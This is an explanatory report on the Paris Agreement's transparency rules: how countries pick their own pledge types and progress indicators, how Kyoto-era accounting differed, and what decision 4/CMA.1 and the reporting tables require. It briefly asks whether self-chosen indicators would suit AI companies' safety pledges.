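# Self-chosen indicators in the Paris Agreement's transparency reports, and whether they would suit AI safety pledges

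## How climate pledges differ and what it takes to track one

The Paris Agreement is the 2015 treaty under which almost every country has agreed to limit climate change. Its central aim is to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels while trying for 1.5 °C. Each Party (a country that has joined the agreement, or the European Union) writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and decides what form it takes and how much to promise, rather than being assigned a share of the necessary cuts. The agreement was made under an older treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose secretariat keeps the public registry of pledges and receives the reports on them.

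Article 4 of UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires each Party to prepare a pledge that it intends to achieve, communicate a new one every five years, and make each one go further than the last. Article 13, which set up the enhanced transparency framework, also requires each Party to report on its progress every two years. The first of these biennial transparency reports was due on 31 December 2024. No Party has a legal duty to hit its target, according to a note in the United Nations legal library. Much of the pressure to deliver therefore has to come from other governments and a country's own citizens, who can use the reports to check whether emissions are going where the government promised.

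Between January 2024 and August 2026, 154 Parties submitted 127 new pledges to the registry, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (*UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches*, 2026). There are 27 fewer pledges than Parties because the European Union's member states share one pledge with the Union. By 9 November 2026, the number of Parties with new pledges had reached 163, according to a draft text from that month's climate conference (UNFCCC, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*, 2026). The United States has left the Agreement for a second time and is no longer a Party (AFP in The Straits Times, *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed*, 2026).

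### One unit and one inventory

Countries emit several greenhouse gases, and a tonne of one does not warm the planet as much as a tonne of another. To add them up, governments convert each gas into carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a chosen period. The 2018 reporting rules (UNFCCC decision 18/CMA.1) set this period at 100 years. They require every Party to take its conversion factors from the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, or from a later IPCC report if the Parties agree on one. Methane's factor in the Fifth Assessment Report is 28, so a million tonnes of methane counts as 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

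A greenhouse gas inventory is a country's estimate, in this unit, of what it emitted and removed in each year. Statisticians calculate nearly all of it, with little direct measurement at chimneys, by multiplying an amount of activity, such as tonnes of coal burnt or head of cattle, by an emission factor. For example, burning 10 million tonnes of coal at 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne adds 24 million tonnes to the inventory. The IPCC's guidelines set out the methods. The rules call for inventories to cover seven gases and five sectors: energy, industrial processes and product use, agriculture, waste, and land use including forestry, which can remove carbon dioxide from the air as well as emit it. National totals exclude fuel for international flights and shipping.

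Two further rules matter for following a trend. A Party that improves its method must recalculate earlier years, so that the change in method is not mistaken for a change in emissions. Parties must also estimate how uncertain their figures are.

National inventories give different pledges a common physical base, because governments record the same kind of quantity by broadly the same methods, whatever they have promised, and the results can be added up. UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025) sums the inventories of 81 Parties and finds that their emissions rose from 31.68 billion tonnes in 2005 to 36.61 billion in 2021, or 15.6 per cent. With land use included, the rise was 12.6 per cent. The total therefore still depends on whether forests are counted, but that ambiguity is small compared with those in the pledges themselves.

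### The kinds of pledge

The secretariat sorts pledges by whether they target emissions, some other measurable outcome, or the carrying out of particular actions. The examples below show pledges as they stood in October 2023 and come mostly from *NDC Progress Indicators* (Wartmann, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023), a guide for officials published by the German development agency GIZ.

The most familiar kind of climate pledge is a cut from a base year. Brazil pledged to cut its emissions to 37 per cent below their 2005 level in 2025 and 50 per cent below it in 2030. Its 2005 emissions were around 2.4 billion tonnes, so the targets are roughly 1.5 and 1.2 billion tonnes. Recalculating the 2005 figure would change both tonnages without changing the pledge.

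Morocco, like many developing countries, pledged a cut from a baseline scenario, which is a projection of emissions without the pledged measures, also called business as usual. Its 2030 target was 45.5 per cent below that projection. UNFCCC notes that pledges of this type usually leave room for emissions to grow, since the projections themselves usually rise. If a scenario has emissions rising by half, a 20 per cent cut from it still leaves them a fifth higher than at the start. No inventory can confirm the scenario, because it describes a world that never comes about, and a government can make its own target easier to meet by projecting high emissions.

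Argentina pledged to keep its net emissions in 2030 within a fixed limit of 359 million tonnes. The limit isn't set relative to a base year, though Argentina compared it with its 2016 emissions, about 364 million tonnes, to indicate how ambitious it was.

India pledged to cut its emissions per unit of gross domestic product (GDP) to 45 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030. Wartmann and colleagues warn in a footnote that a country with strong economic growth can meet such a target with little climate action. For example, if an economy triples in size while its emissions rise by 65 per cent, its emissions per unit of GDP fall by 45 per cent.

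A cumulative budget caps total emissions over several years, as New Zealand's does for 2021 to 2030. This type of pledge is the closest to what matters for the climate, since warming depends much more on accumulated carbon dioxide than on emissions in any single year. It also prevents a country from emitting freely until shortly before the deadline, which a one-year target allows.

China's pledge combined several types. It said that carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030, without specifying a peak level, and that the country would reach carbon neutrality before 2060, meaning that removals would balance its remaining emissions. (Some Parties already have this balance and pledge to keep it.) China also set non-emission targets for 2030. Non-fossil sources were to supply around 25 per cent of its primary energy, and the volume of timber standing in its forests was to grow by 6 billion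 cubic metres over 2005. Energy statistics and forest surveys track these targets, and the inventory reflects their effect only indirectly. A country can raise its non-fossil share while burning more coal every year if its total energy use grows fast enough.

Pledges to carry out policies are at the far end of the range. Cape Verde committed itself to a gradual shift to low-carbon public transport, with a target that 50 per cent of newly acquired buses be electric by 2025. A pledge of this type need not include a number. A Party may simply list laws and programmes, and tracking the pledge then means checking whether they exist and how far they have progressed.

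Some of this variety is deliberate. Under Article 4, developed countries should lead with absolute, economy-wide cuts, while developing countries are encouraged to move towards economy-wide targets over time. Promising an absolute cut today might commit a poor country to staying poor, so pledges measured against GDP or a baseline scenario gave such countries an option they could accept.

### Conditional and unconditional parts

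Many developing countries split their pledges into an unconditional part, which they will deliver with their own resources, and a conditional part, which they will deliver only if they receive finance, technology or help with building capacity. Of the 45.5 per cent in Morocco's pledge, 18.3 percentage points were unconditional.

Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026), a Press Trust of India report on the secretariat's latest synthesis of pledges, gives the expected fall in global emissions from 2019 to 2035 as 6 per cent if countries carry out only the unconditional parts of their pledges, and 9 per cent if they also carry out the conditional parts. A third of the larger cut therefore depends on support that may not arrive.

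A pledge split into unconditional and conditional parts has two target levels to track, and which one applies depends partly on other governments. When the secretariat assessed progress in 2025, it considered only the unconditional parts. This avoids blaming a country for money it never received, but leaves the rest of the pledge unassessed.

### Four things needed to track any pledge

To track a pledge, a Party first selects an indicator, which is a quantity or quality that shows its progress, such as total net emissions, the share of renewable electricity or the stage a law has reached. The reference point is the starting value with which the indicator is compared, and it can come from a base year or a baseline scenario. The target level is the value the indicator should reach by the end of the pledge period. The current value is the latest figure for the indicator. If that figure comes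 from an inventory, it is generally allowed to be up to two years old when the Party submits its report.

With numbers for all four, progress is a simple fraction:

progress = (current value − reference point) ÷ (target level − reference point)

Wartmann and colleagues illustrate this with home insulation. A country had 200,000 insulated households in 2020 and aimed to add 50,000 by 2023. In 2023 it had 240,000, so it had added 40,000 of the 50,000, a result of 0.8. A result between 0 and 1 means the country has moved towards its target, 1 or more means it has reached it, and a negative result means it has moved backwards. To judge whether the pace is good enough, one has to compare the result with the share of the pledge period that has passed.

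Several types of pledge do not fit the formula as it stands. In the secretariat's method, a fixed-level pledge has no reference point, so the current value is compared only with the target. A pledge set against a baseline scenario is tracked by checking whether each year's emissions are below the scenario's figure for that year. A country with an emissions budget should use it in proportion to the time elapsed, so it should have used about a fifth after two years of a ten-year period. A peak-year pledge usually has no target level, and the secretariat concluded that nobody can assess progress in implementing one, only whether the peak eventually occurred.

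How a country's progress is judged depends heavily on the type of pledge it made, as an invented example shows. The country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2020, 103 million in 2021 and 106 million in 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, its economy grew by 12 per cent and the share of renewables in its electricity rose from 20 to 22 per cent. Its planners' baseline scenario put emissions at 110 million tonnes in 2022 and 150 million in 2030. The table shows how its progress in 2022 would be judged under seven pledges it might have made.

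| Pledge | Value in 2022 | Compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below 2020 emissions by 2030 | 106 Mt | 100 Mt in 2020, 80 Mt as target | Regress (−30% of the way) |
| 20% below the baseline scenario by 2030 | 106 Mt | 110 Mt in the scenario for 2022 | Progress |
| No more than 115 Mt in 2030 | 106 Mt | 115 Mt | Already at target |
| 30% less per unit of GDP than in 2020, by 2030 | 0.95 (2020 = 1) | 1 in 2020, 0.70 as target | Progress (18% of the way) |
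| 950 Mt in total over 2021–2030 | 209 Mt used | 190 Mt, two tenths of the budget | Overspent |
| Emissions to peak before 2030 | 106 Mt | No level stated | No verdict yet |
| 35% renewable electricity by 2030 | 22% | 20% in 2020, 35% as target | Progress (13% of the way) |

*Mt = million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. All figures are invented.*

Emissions are the same in every row, and each verdict is correct for its pledge. The fourth row's pledge may be fairer than the first's for a country that still has many people to connect to the grid. But a government that expects growth can tell in advance which kinds of pledge will make its record look better.

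How much an outsider can check also varies from row to row. Anyone with the three inventory figures can calculate the first, third and fifth rows, whether or not the country made those pledges. Checking the GDP row takes one more published statistic, and checking the renewables row takes data from outside the inventory. The baseline row depends on the planners' scenario, which outsiders can criticize as a model but cannot measure.

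Under the reporting rules, each Party chooses its own indicator as well as its own pledge, as long as the indicator is relevant to the pledge. This was how negotiators made one reporting system serve every type of pledge. Urrutia, a co-author of the GIZ guide, says in her training slides, *NDC Progress indicators* (2024), that using indicators lets the framework accommodate the diversity of pledges. That does not settle whether anyone can track progress when each country has chosen its own measure. Climate policy has an advantage here, because there is still an inventory in tonnes alongside the chosen indicators. The companies that build the most capable AI models also write their own safety pledges, but they have no such common unit.

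## From Kyoto's single unit to the accounting guidance of 2018

The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, used one measure for all targets instead of letting countries choose their own. Each target was a number of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over a fixed period, and a country met its target if it held enough permits at the end to cover its emissions. Governments adopted the Protocol in December 1997, and it entered into force in February 2005.

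### How Kyoto counted

Only the "Annex I" countries, meaning the industrialised countries and the formerly communist economies then moving to markets, had targets under the Kyoto Protocol. According to UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amounts* (2017), 37 of them and the European Community committed to cutting emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Governments negotiated the individual targets and wrote them into the treaty. These ranged from a cut of 8 per cent for the European Community to a rise of 10 per cent for Iceland. The United States had a target of a 7 per cent cut but never ratified the Protocol.

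The 2008 edition of the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount* explains how a percentage target was converted into a number of tonnes, called the assigned amount. For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and promised an 8 per cent cut could emit an average of 92 million tonnes a year, or 460 million over five years. After outside experts had reviewed its inventory and calculation, the country could issue itself 460 million units, each an allowance to emit one tonne. Once the secretariat had recorded the assigned amount, nobody could change it for the rest of the period. Brazil's pledge under the Paris Agreement has no such fixed tonnage.

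A country could still trade units with other countries that had targets, or earn more by paying for projects that cut emissions elsewhere. Projects in developing countries created new units, which raised the total that Annex I countries could emit. Under separate rules for forests and farmland, countries had to count emissions and removals from planting and clearing forests, but could choose whether to count other activities, such as managing existing forests. A country that chose to count one of these had to keep counting it until the period ended, even if this made its target harder to meet.

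Compliance was tested by subtracting the units a country held from its emissions. If the invented country emitted 470 million tonnes and held 460 million units, it was 10 million short. It had 100 days after the last review to buy the missing units. If it still fell short, the enforcement branch of a Compliance Committee would declare it in breach and apply the consequences set out in decision 27/CMP.1 (UNFCCC, 2005). The country would lose 1.3 times the excess, or 13 million tonnes, from its allowance for the next period. It would also lose the right to sell units and have to submit a plan within three months explaining why it had missed the target and how it would meet the next one. It could appeal only on the ground that the branch had denied it due process.

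Reviewers could also recommend an adjustment to a country's emissions figures if they found its inventory incomplete or badly prepared and the country did not correct it. Any adjustment had to be conservative, so it lowered the figure for the base year, which shrank the country's allowance, or raised the figure for the target period. If the country objected, the enforcement branch decided.

The system was strict, but it had gaps. The 1.3 rule worked only on a country that took a target for the next period, and the list of countries with targets changed for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. More seriously, some targets were very easy to meet. *Surplus decisions explained* (2013), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, puts the unused allowances from the first period at over 13 billion tonnes, including 5.8 billion held by Russia and 2.6 billion by Ukraine. When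 governments set the targets, emissions in many of the formerly communist countries were already well below the promised level. The recession that began in 2008 added to the surplus in western Europe. The common unit made it easy to see whether a country had met its target, but a country could meet it without doing anything to cut emissions.

### Two reporting systems after Copenhagen

Kyoto also left out the developing countries, and global emissions kept rising. At the Copenhagen conference of 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor treaty, and countries instead put forward their own pledges for 2020. The following year, at Cancún, governments brought these pledges into the UN process. Developed countries pledged economy-wide emission targets and developing countries pledged many kinds of action, and much of the present variety began with these pledges.

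The Cancún conference also created new reports to go with the pledges, and governments settled the details in Durban in 2011. Yu, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Enhanced Transparency Framework and Its Modalities*, describe the resulting requirements for developed and developing countries as more alike than before but still separate. They write from the developing countries' side. One was China's lead negotiator on transparency, and another co-facilitated the technical talks on the Paris reporting rules.

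| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas inventory | Every year | Inside the other reports |
| National communication (the full report) | Every four years | Every four years |
| Shorter report | Biennial report, from 2014 | Biennial update report, from 2014; optional timing for the least developed countries and small island states |
| Check by experts | Technical review | Technical analysis |
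| Discussion among governments | Others assess and compare progress towards the 2020 target | "Facilitative sharing of views" |

How often developing countries reported also depended on the support they received. Villate, in *Starting Points for GHG Accounting of Developing Country Parties*, cites a 2015 study by Ellis and Moarif of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It found that most developed countries reported fully and on time, while reports from developing countries were often late and varied widely in completeness. Ellis and Moarif also found that the rules did not require countries to report everything a reader needs to understand a pledge and judge progress towards it.

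Yu and colleagues trace the argument over the two systems to the mid-2000s. Developed countries wanted one framework for everyone, with some leeway only for the least developed countries and small island states, because they thought nobody could track progress properly without comparable reports. Developing countries replied that they lacked the capacity for this, and that separate rules let them take on reporting at their own pace. Both sides still held these positions at the Paris meeting in December 2015.

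The Paris Agreement replaced Kyoto's assigned amounts and the two sets of biennial reports. Article 13 created a single framework for all Parties, with flexibility for developing countries that need it. Article 4.13 added a duty to account, under which each Party must show how it counts emissions and removals towards its pledge. In doing so, it must avoid double counting and promote accuracy, completeness, comparability and several other principles. Blank, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accounting for Nationally Determined Contributions* that this duty was new for countries that never had Kyoto targets. They also note that negotiators never defined one of the principles, "environmental integrity", and suggest it could mean that actual emissions are no higher than those accounted for.

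The word "accounting" lost much of its old meaning under the Paris Agreement, because a Party has no allowance to use up and no units to hand in. Each Party accounts for its pledge in the terms it chose for that pledge, so governments still had to decide how much of the accounting method it could choose as well. Paragraph 31 of decision 1/CP.21, which they adopted with the Agreement, listed four things that the accounting guidance had to ensure and left the rest to further talks.

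### What governments wanted between 2016 and 2018

Those talks ended at the Katowice conference in December 2018. A week before the end, three approaches were still under discussion: one set of accounting rules binding on everybody, separate rules for developed and developing countries, and a text that left most of the choices to each government. All three appear in UNFCCC's draft of 7 December 2018, written by the co-chairs of the talks, where square brackets mark wording not yet agreed. Depending on which brackets one removes, the accounting clause either obliges all Parties to apply the guidance or obliges only developed countries and recommends it to the others. A similar clause, on the information a Party gives to explain its pledge, had a weaker option under which Parties "may include" the information "as appropriate".

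Supporters of one detailed rulebook mostly argued that it would make Parties' progress comparable. If one Party counts forests and another doesn't, or one builds its baseline carefully and another picks a convenient number, the sum of their progress means very little. Developed countries had been making this argument for a decade. Supporters of two sets of rules argued from capacity and responsibility. A ministry with a handful of staff cannot do the work of the German environment agency, and developed countries had accepted under the 1992 Convention that they should lead. Developing countries had long held this view. The draft doesn't list the countries behind each bracket, but the wording that separates the two groups closely fits developing countries' earlier position.

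The argument for wide discretion was instead that countries had joined the Paris Agreement on the understanding that they would decide the form of their own pledges, and that a sufficiently detailed accounting rule could take that decision away from them. If every Party had to account in tonnes, a pledge to buy electric buses would become a pledge about emissions, whether or not the government wanted that. Wide discretion would have suited any government with such a pledge, rich or poor, though the countries with the most unusual pledges were mostly developing ones.

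Governments also disagreed about what countries should account for. Some options in the draft would have had developed countries account for the finance and technology they promised to poorer ones, and others covered adaptation (measures to cope with a changing climate). The final accounting guidance deals only with emissions and removals, although a Party may include other things in its pledge.

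On 15 December 2018 governments adopted the final text, known as decision 4/CMA.1 and published as UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018). Its rules are binding and the same for all Parties. The text had changed since the draft of eight days earlier.

| Subject | Draft of 7 December | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the accounting guidance | Undecided between all Parties and developed countries only | All Parties |
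| Pledges that IPCC methods do not cover | Party explains its method and estimates the effect on emissions | Party explains its method |
| Projections used in accounting | Avoid over- or underestimating | Strive to avoid over- or underestimating |
| Updates to a reference point | Should not aim to reduce the pledge's ambition | No such condition |
| Review of the guidance | Starts 2023, decision 2024 | Starts 2027, decision 2028 |

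Every change except the one in the first row loosens the rules or delays their revision. Governments seem to have agreed on a single text for everyone partly by asking less of everyone, though the two documents alone can't prove this. The change in the second row probably matters most for comparing pledges. The draft would have required a Party with a target for buses or forest area to work out the target's effect on its emissions as well. The final text drops that requirement, so a pledge outside the IPCC's methods can stay entirely in its own unit.

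### What decision 4/CMA.1 requires

Annex I of the decision lists what a Party must explain when it communicates a pledge, and annex II covers how it must account for that pledge in its later biennial transparency reports. Parties report through a set of common tables called the structured summary.

Under annex I, a Party must give the reference point and its value, the target in numbers, its data sources and the circumstances in which it might update the reference values. It must also state the period covered, whether the target is for a single year or several, and which sectors and gases are included. If it uses a baseline scenario, it must explain the scenario's assumptions and models. It must also argue that its pledge is fair and ambitious for a country in its position. A Party has to provide all this only "as applicable" to its pledge. If it pledges a policy with no measurable reference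 point, it can provide "other relevant information" instead.

Annex II follows the four headings that governments set in Paris, starting with common methods and metrics. Parties must count emissions and removals with IPCC-assessed methods and in line with the reporting rules. This common way of measuring a tonne is what remains of Kyoto's single unit, and it works well for any pledge expressed in tonnes.

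If IPCC methods can't account for a pledge, the Party must provide information on its own method. For example, the IPCC has methods for estimating emissions from diesel, but Cape Verde has a target for electric buses. Whether half of all newly acquired buses are electric depends on how "bus" and "newly acquired" are defined, and on who keeps the register. Cape Verde would have to describe its method, but the annex sets no standard for that method and gives nobody the job of approving it. The guide that Blank and colleagues wrote to help countries apply the rules doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only emission targets and explicitly excludes others, such as a share of renewable energy.

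The next heading is consistency between the pledge and the reports on it. A Party must keep the same scope, definitions, data sources, assumptions and methods throughout, and its emissions data should match its inventory. It may make technical changes to its reference point or projections if its inventory has changed or if it has improved accuracy while keeping its methods consistent. It must report any such change openly.

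An example shows how far this protects a target. A country pledges to keep its 2030 emissions 20 per cent below a baseline scenario of 150 million tonnes, which gives a target of 120 million. Its statisticians then find that they have undercounted methane from landfills by 5 million tonnes a year. They correct the scenario to 155 million and the target becomes 124 million, which is reasonable, because measured emissions have gone up by the same 5 million. But suppose the planners raise the scenario to 165 million because the economy is growing faster than they assumed. The target is now 132 million, and the country can emit 12 million tonnes more than it first promised. The government could claim that it has merely fed better data into the same model, and nothing in the annex clearly forbids this. The condition that negotiators dropped from the draft would have given critics grounds to object,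 although proving that a government *aimed* to weaken its pledge would have been hard. Because the country must disclose the change, critics can still compare it with the circumstances for updates that the country gave at the start.

The third heading is coverage. Parties must strive to include all categories of emissions and removals in their pledges, and once they include one they must continue to do so. The second requirement generalizes the Kyoto rule for forest management. It stops a country from counting its forests while they grow and leaving them out after a bad fire season, but it doesn't require a country to include forests or methane in the first place. Under the last heading, a Party that leaves a category out must explain why, but the annex doesn't define what counts as a good reason.

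The legal force of the guidance depends largely on the words "shall" and "strive". The main body of the decision provides that Parties "shall" account for their pledges in accordance with annex II, which turns the annex's plain statements, such as that Parties maintain consistency, into obligations. Parties must also explain exclusions and avoid double counting. If one country sells another the right to count 5 million tonnes of its cuts, for example, the seller has to add those 5 million back to its own figures. Governments adopted detailed rules for such sales at Glasgow in 2021. Parties need only "strive" to include all categories and to avoid skewed projections, the two areas where a government has the most room to make its record look better than it is.

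Even the firm duties concern how a Party counts. A country that counts correctly but misses its target by a wide margin has complied with decision 4/CMA.1. Under Kyoto, it would have owed 1.3 tonnes for every tonne of excess.

### Optional for the first pledge

Governments had agreed in Paris that the accounting guidance would be mandatory from a Party's second pledge onwards and optional for its first. Decision 4/CMA.1 repeats this. An updated first pledge still counts as a first pledge, so the guidance is optional for most of the 2030 targets that countries are now reporting on.

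Blank and colleagues are right to call accounting mandatory for all Parties, since Article 4.13 applies to every pledge. But Article 4.13 contains only principles, and the rules on methods, technical changes and coverage that make them usable are in annex II. A Party that has not opted in to the guidance can revise its baseline for a 2030 target without meeting either of the two conditions for technical changes. Before drawing conclusions from differences between reports on 2030 targets, a reader therefore has to check whether each Party chose to apply the guidance.

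The rules will take some time to have their full effect. Because inventories can lag by two years, the report due at the end of 2032 is the first that must show what a country emitted in 2030. For a pledge covering 2031 to 2035, the first report that must contain any data from the period is due at the end of 2034, sixteen years after governments adopted the guidance. Annex I applies sooner, because a Party must supply the information it requires along with the pledge. It applies to a Party's new pledge for 2035 if that pledge is the Party's second.

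The review of both annexes is due to start in 2027, with a decision in 2028. By then, most Parties will have used the accounting guidance voluntarily or not at all, so negotiators will have to judge it largely on reports that did not need to follow it. In 2018 governments also postponed until 2024 deciding whether to give further guidance on the features of the pledges themselves. Without such guidance, a better accounting rule can make each country's figures more reliable, but the figures will still measure different things.

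## How a country selects an indicator and reports on it

The accounting guidance covers how a Party counts progress towards its pledge. Paragraphs 64 to 79 of UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* set out, in four pages, what the Party must publish about that progress. They cover the process from describing the pledge to stating, years later, whether the Party kept it. Governments adopted these reporting rules at the same Katowice conference but left the design of the reporting tables to later talks, which ended at Glasgow in 2021.

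### Describing the pledge and selecting indicators

Under paragraph 64, a Party first describes the pledge against which it will track progress, including the type of target, whether it intends to use emission cuts traded with other countries, and any updates since its last report. The other items, such as the reference point and the sectors covered, largely match what a Party provides under the accounting guidance when it makes its pledge, and in both cases it gives them only "as applicable". Repeating them helps because the pledge may be several years old by then and its reference value may have changed.

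The Party then identifies the indicators it has selected. Paragraph 65 sets one condition, that they be "relevant" to the pledge, and allows them to be "either qualitative or quantitative". Paragraph 66 gives optional examples: net emissions, the percentage cut in emissions per unit of GDP, hectares of new forest, the share of renewable energy, carbon neutrality, or a qualitative indicator for a particular policy.

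The reporting rules do not define an indicator, according to the UNFCCC's *Information necessary to track progress in implementing and achieving nationally determined contributions* (2023), a course for the experts who review the reports. The course quotes the European Environment Agency, which defines an indicator as a measure, "generally quantitative", that makes a complex matter simple to follow, and the OECD, which defines it as a parameter or a value derived from parameters. A government's account of a bill's progress through parliament does not fit either definition very well, but the reporting rules allow it.

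The course also suggests indicators for each type of pledge.

| Type of pledge | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| Cut from a base year | Emissions in the base year and now; tonnes cut |
| Cut from a baseline scenario | Emissions in the scenario; the GDP, population or fuel demand behind it; the current gap below it |
| Cut per unit of GDP | Emissions and GDP, in the base year and now |
| Peak in emissions | Emissions in every year so far |
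| Policies | Stage each policy has reached; what would have happened without it; its estimated effect on emissions; number of policies; support received |

The last row combines very different indicators. An estimate of a policy's effect on emissions relates directly to the climate, but a count of a government's policies measures effort and the total foreign support it has received measures income, and both can rise while emissions are rising.

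The requirement that an indicator be relevant is weak because the country itself argues that its indicator is relevant. Paragraph 76 requires the country to describe how each indicator relates to its pledge, and reviewers are not allowed to judge whether the indicator is adequate. Suppose a country has pledged to cut its total emissions by 20 per cent. It could select total emissions, emissions from power stations, or the number of wind turbines it has built. All three are relevant, but only total emissions can show whether the country is on course to meet its pledge.

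A pledge can also contain several targets, as China's does, and according to the course, a Party should select a different indicator for each. The course also allows for a Party to use one indicator to track progress and another to judge the final result. That may be sensible where good data arrive late, but readers could then follow one measure for most of a decade and see the outcome reported in another.

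### Comparing the latest value with the starting point

For each indicator, a Party must report the value at the reference point (paragraph 67) and the most recent value for each reporting year during the pledge period (paragraph 68). Paragraph 69 then requires the Party to compare the most recent value with the reference point, not with the target. For example, the European Union's entry in UNFCCC's *Compilation of Examples of Indicators for Adaptation and Mitigation Component* (2026) satisfies this rule by putting net emissions in 2022 at 31.8 per cent below the 1990 level. A reader who wants to know whether the pace is good enough has to compare that figure with the 55 per cent promised for 2030.

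Paragraph 67 also requires a Party to update the reference value "in accordance with any recalculation" of its inventory, "as appropriate". Like the recalculation of earlier inventory years, this update is meant to keep a change of method from being mistaken for progress or failure. Assigned amounts under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, stayed fixed.

How an update affects a country depends on its pledge. Suppose that a country emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year, and that its statisticians later discover gas pipeline leaks of 5 million tonnes in every year. If the country pledged a 20 per cent cut, its reference point rises to 105 million tonnes and its target from 80 to 84 million, so it has to cut a further 1 million tonnes. If it instead pledged to stay below 80 million tonnes, the limit stays the same and it has to cut a further 5 million. A government with a percentage pledge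 therefore has less to lose from improving its inventory, which is a point in favour of such pledges.

The duty to update in paragraph 67 mentions only the inventory. An indicator may also depend on other statistics that national offices revise, such as GDP, an energy balance or a forest survey. Guyana has stated that it will recalculate its energy indicators if its energy balance changes, but paragraph 67 does not clearly require this.

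### Explaining the figures

Most of the remaining paragraphs cover what a reader needs to understand the figures. Under paragraph 73, a Party defines each indicator and any sector it defines differently from its inventory. Paragraphs 74 and 75 require it to describe its methods for the target, the indicators and, "to the extent possible", the baseline scenario. This includes the main assumptions, data sources and models, and any conditions on the pledge. Under paragraph 76, it must explain how its method matches the one behind the original pledge, where it departs from its latest inventory, and how it avoided counting any emission cut twice. Paragraphs 71 and 72 link these requirements to the accounting guidance, which is optional for a first pledge.

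Paragraph 78 applies to the few pledges made up of adaptation measures or economic diversification plans that also cut emissions. A country that depends on oil exports might make such a pledge. A country that does so must describe the social and economic consequences of climate measures, what it is doing about those consequences, and the obstacles it faces in dealing with them.

Paragraph 77 requires each Party to report the information in a structured summary. Whatever indicators it selects, the Party must also give, "where applicable", the emissions and removals covered by its pledge, which is the closest these rules come to a common measure of progress. According to the UNFCCC course, reviewers can expect this requirement to apply in the vast majority of cases, because most targets relate to at least one sector of the inventory. If a pledge's emission totals exclude forests and other land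 use, the Party must add their contribution for each target year, again where applicable.

This partly answers the objection that self-chosen indicators can't be compared. A country that tracks its share of renewable electricity should also list the tonnes its power stations emit. The totals still differ in coverage, as one pledge may include the whole economy and another only energy. The rules also do not oblige a Party to judge its progress by these totals if it has selected another indicator.

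### The verdict at the end

Paragraph 70 applies to the first report that contains data for the final year of the pledge. In that report, the Party states whether it achieved its target, based on the latest value of each indicator. At Glasgow, the Parties later turned this into a short block at the foot of a table. There the Party restates the target, repeats the reference point, gives the final value, compares them and enters "yes" or "no" with an explanation.

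The government that made the pledge and selected the indicator also reports whether it met the pledge. This matters little for a pledge in tonnes of emissions, because outsiders can recalculate the result from the country's emissions inventory. It matters more if the indicator is qualitative. A government that promised a "gradual shift" to cleaner transport can report success after almost any shift, and nobody can disprove the claim by calculation.

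### What the rules leave open

The rules do not require a common indicator, or even recommend a small core set that every Party should report alongside its own. Two countries with identical pledges may select different indicators, and different numbers of them. An indicator need not be a number, concern emissions, or cover the whole pledge. Paragraphs 64 to 79 do not expressly forbid a Party to replace an indicator between reports, although the duty to explain its methods should reveal the change.

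Both sides of the earlier argument over comparability can find support in the guiding principles that UNFCCC lists at the start of the rules. One principle is to promote "transparency, accuracy, completeness, consistency and comparability". Another calls for a framework that works in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respecting national sovereignty". When the two conflict over indicators, sovereignty takes precedence over comparability.

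There is a good reason besides politics to let countries choose their own indicators. A single compulsory indicator would have to be total emissions, the only measure available for every country, and by that measure India could fully meet its pledge to cut emissions per unit of GDP and still appear to fail. With self-chosen indicators, however, readers can learn whether each country is keeping its pledge without learning the combined effect of all the pledges.

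### The four tables of the structured summary

Governments adopted the tables in November 2021 as part of decision 5/CMA.3, published as UNFCCC's *Guidance for operationalizing the modalities, procedures and guidelines* (2022). The annex on tracking pledges has twelve numbered tables. These are the first four:

| Table | Subject | What the Party fills in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected indicators | Each indicator, its reference point, any update after a recalculation, and its relation to the pledge |
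| 2 | Definitions | The meaning of each indicator, and of any sector defined differently from the inventory |
| 3 | Methods and accounting | How the Party calculated targets, baselines and indicators, and how it followed the accounting guidance |
| 4 | Progress | Unit, reference value, a value for each year, target level, target year, comparison, traded emission cuts, final verdict |

The structured summary consists of these four tables together. Only these four of the twelve tables have titles that begin with "Structured summary". The 2018 rules support this reading, since paragraph 77 places everything from paragraphs 65 to 76 in the summary, including the definitions and methods, which are not in table 4. The course for reviewers also lists all four. Some documents, apparently including the secretariat's 2025 synthesis, use the name for table 4 alone, understandably, since it contains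 nearly all the numbers. A finding about "the structured summary" may therefore concern only that table.

Table 4 supplies part of what paragraph 69 lacks. It has columns for the target level and the target year, so a reader can usually see where the latest value falls between the starting point and the target. A Party can fill in a copy of the table for each target and add rows for supporting figures, such as the yearly values of its baseline scenario. Conditional targets have no column of their own. A Party "may" describe them in a box for remarks, where they are easy to overlook.

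Table 3 is the longest and consists mostly of prose. It lists the requirements of the accounting guidance, and for each one the Party explains how it met the requirement or points to the relevant section of its report. The Party must explain, for example, how it avoided skewed projections and why it left out any category of emissions. The table separates requirements that apply to every pledge from those that apply only from the second pledge onwards, so readers can also use it to find out whether a Party opted in to the guidance for its 2030 target.

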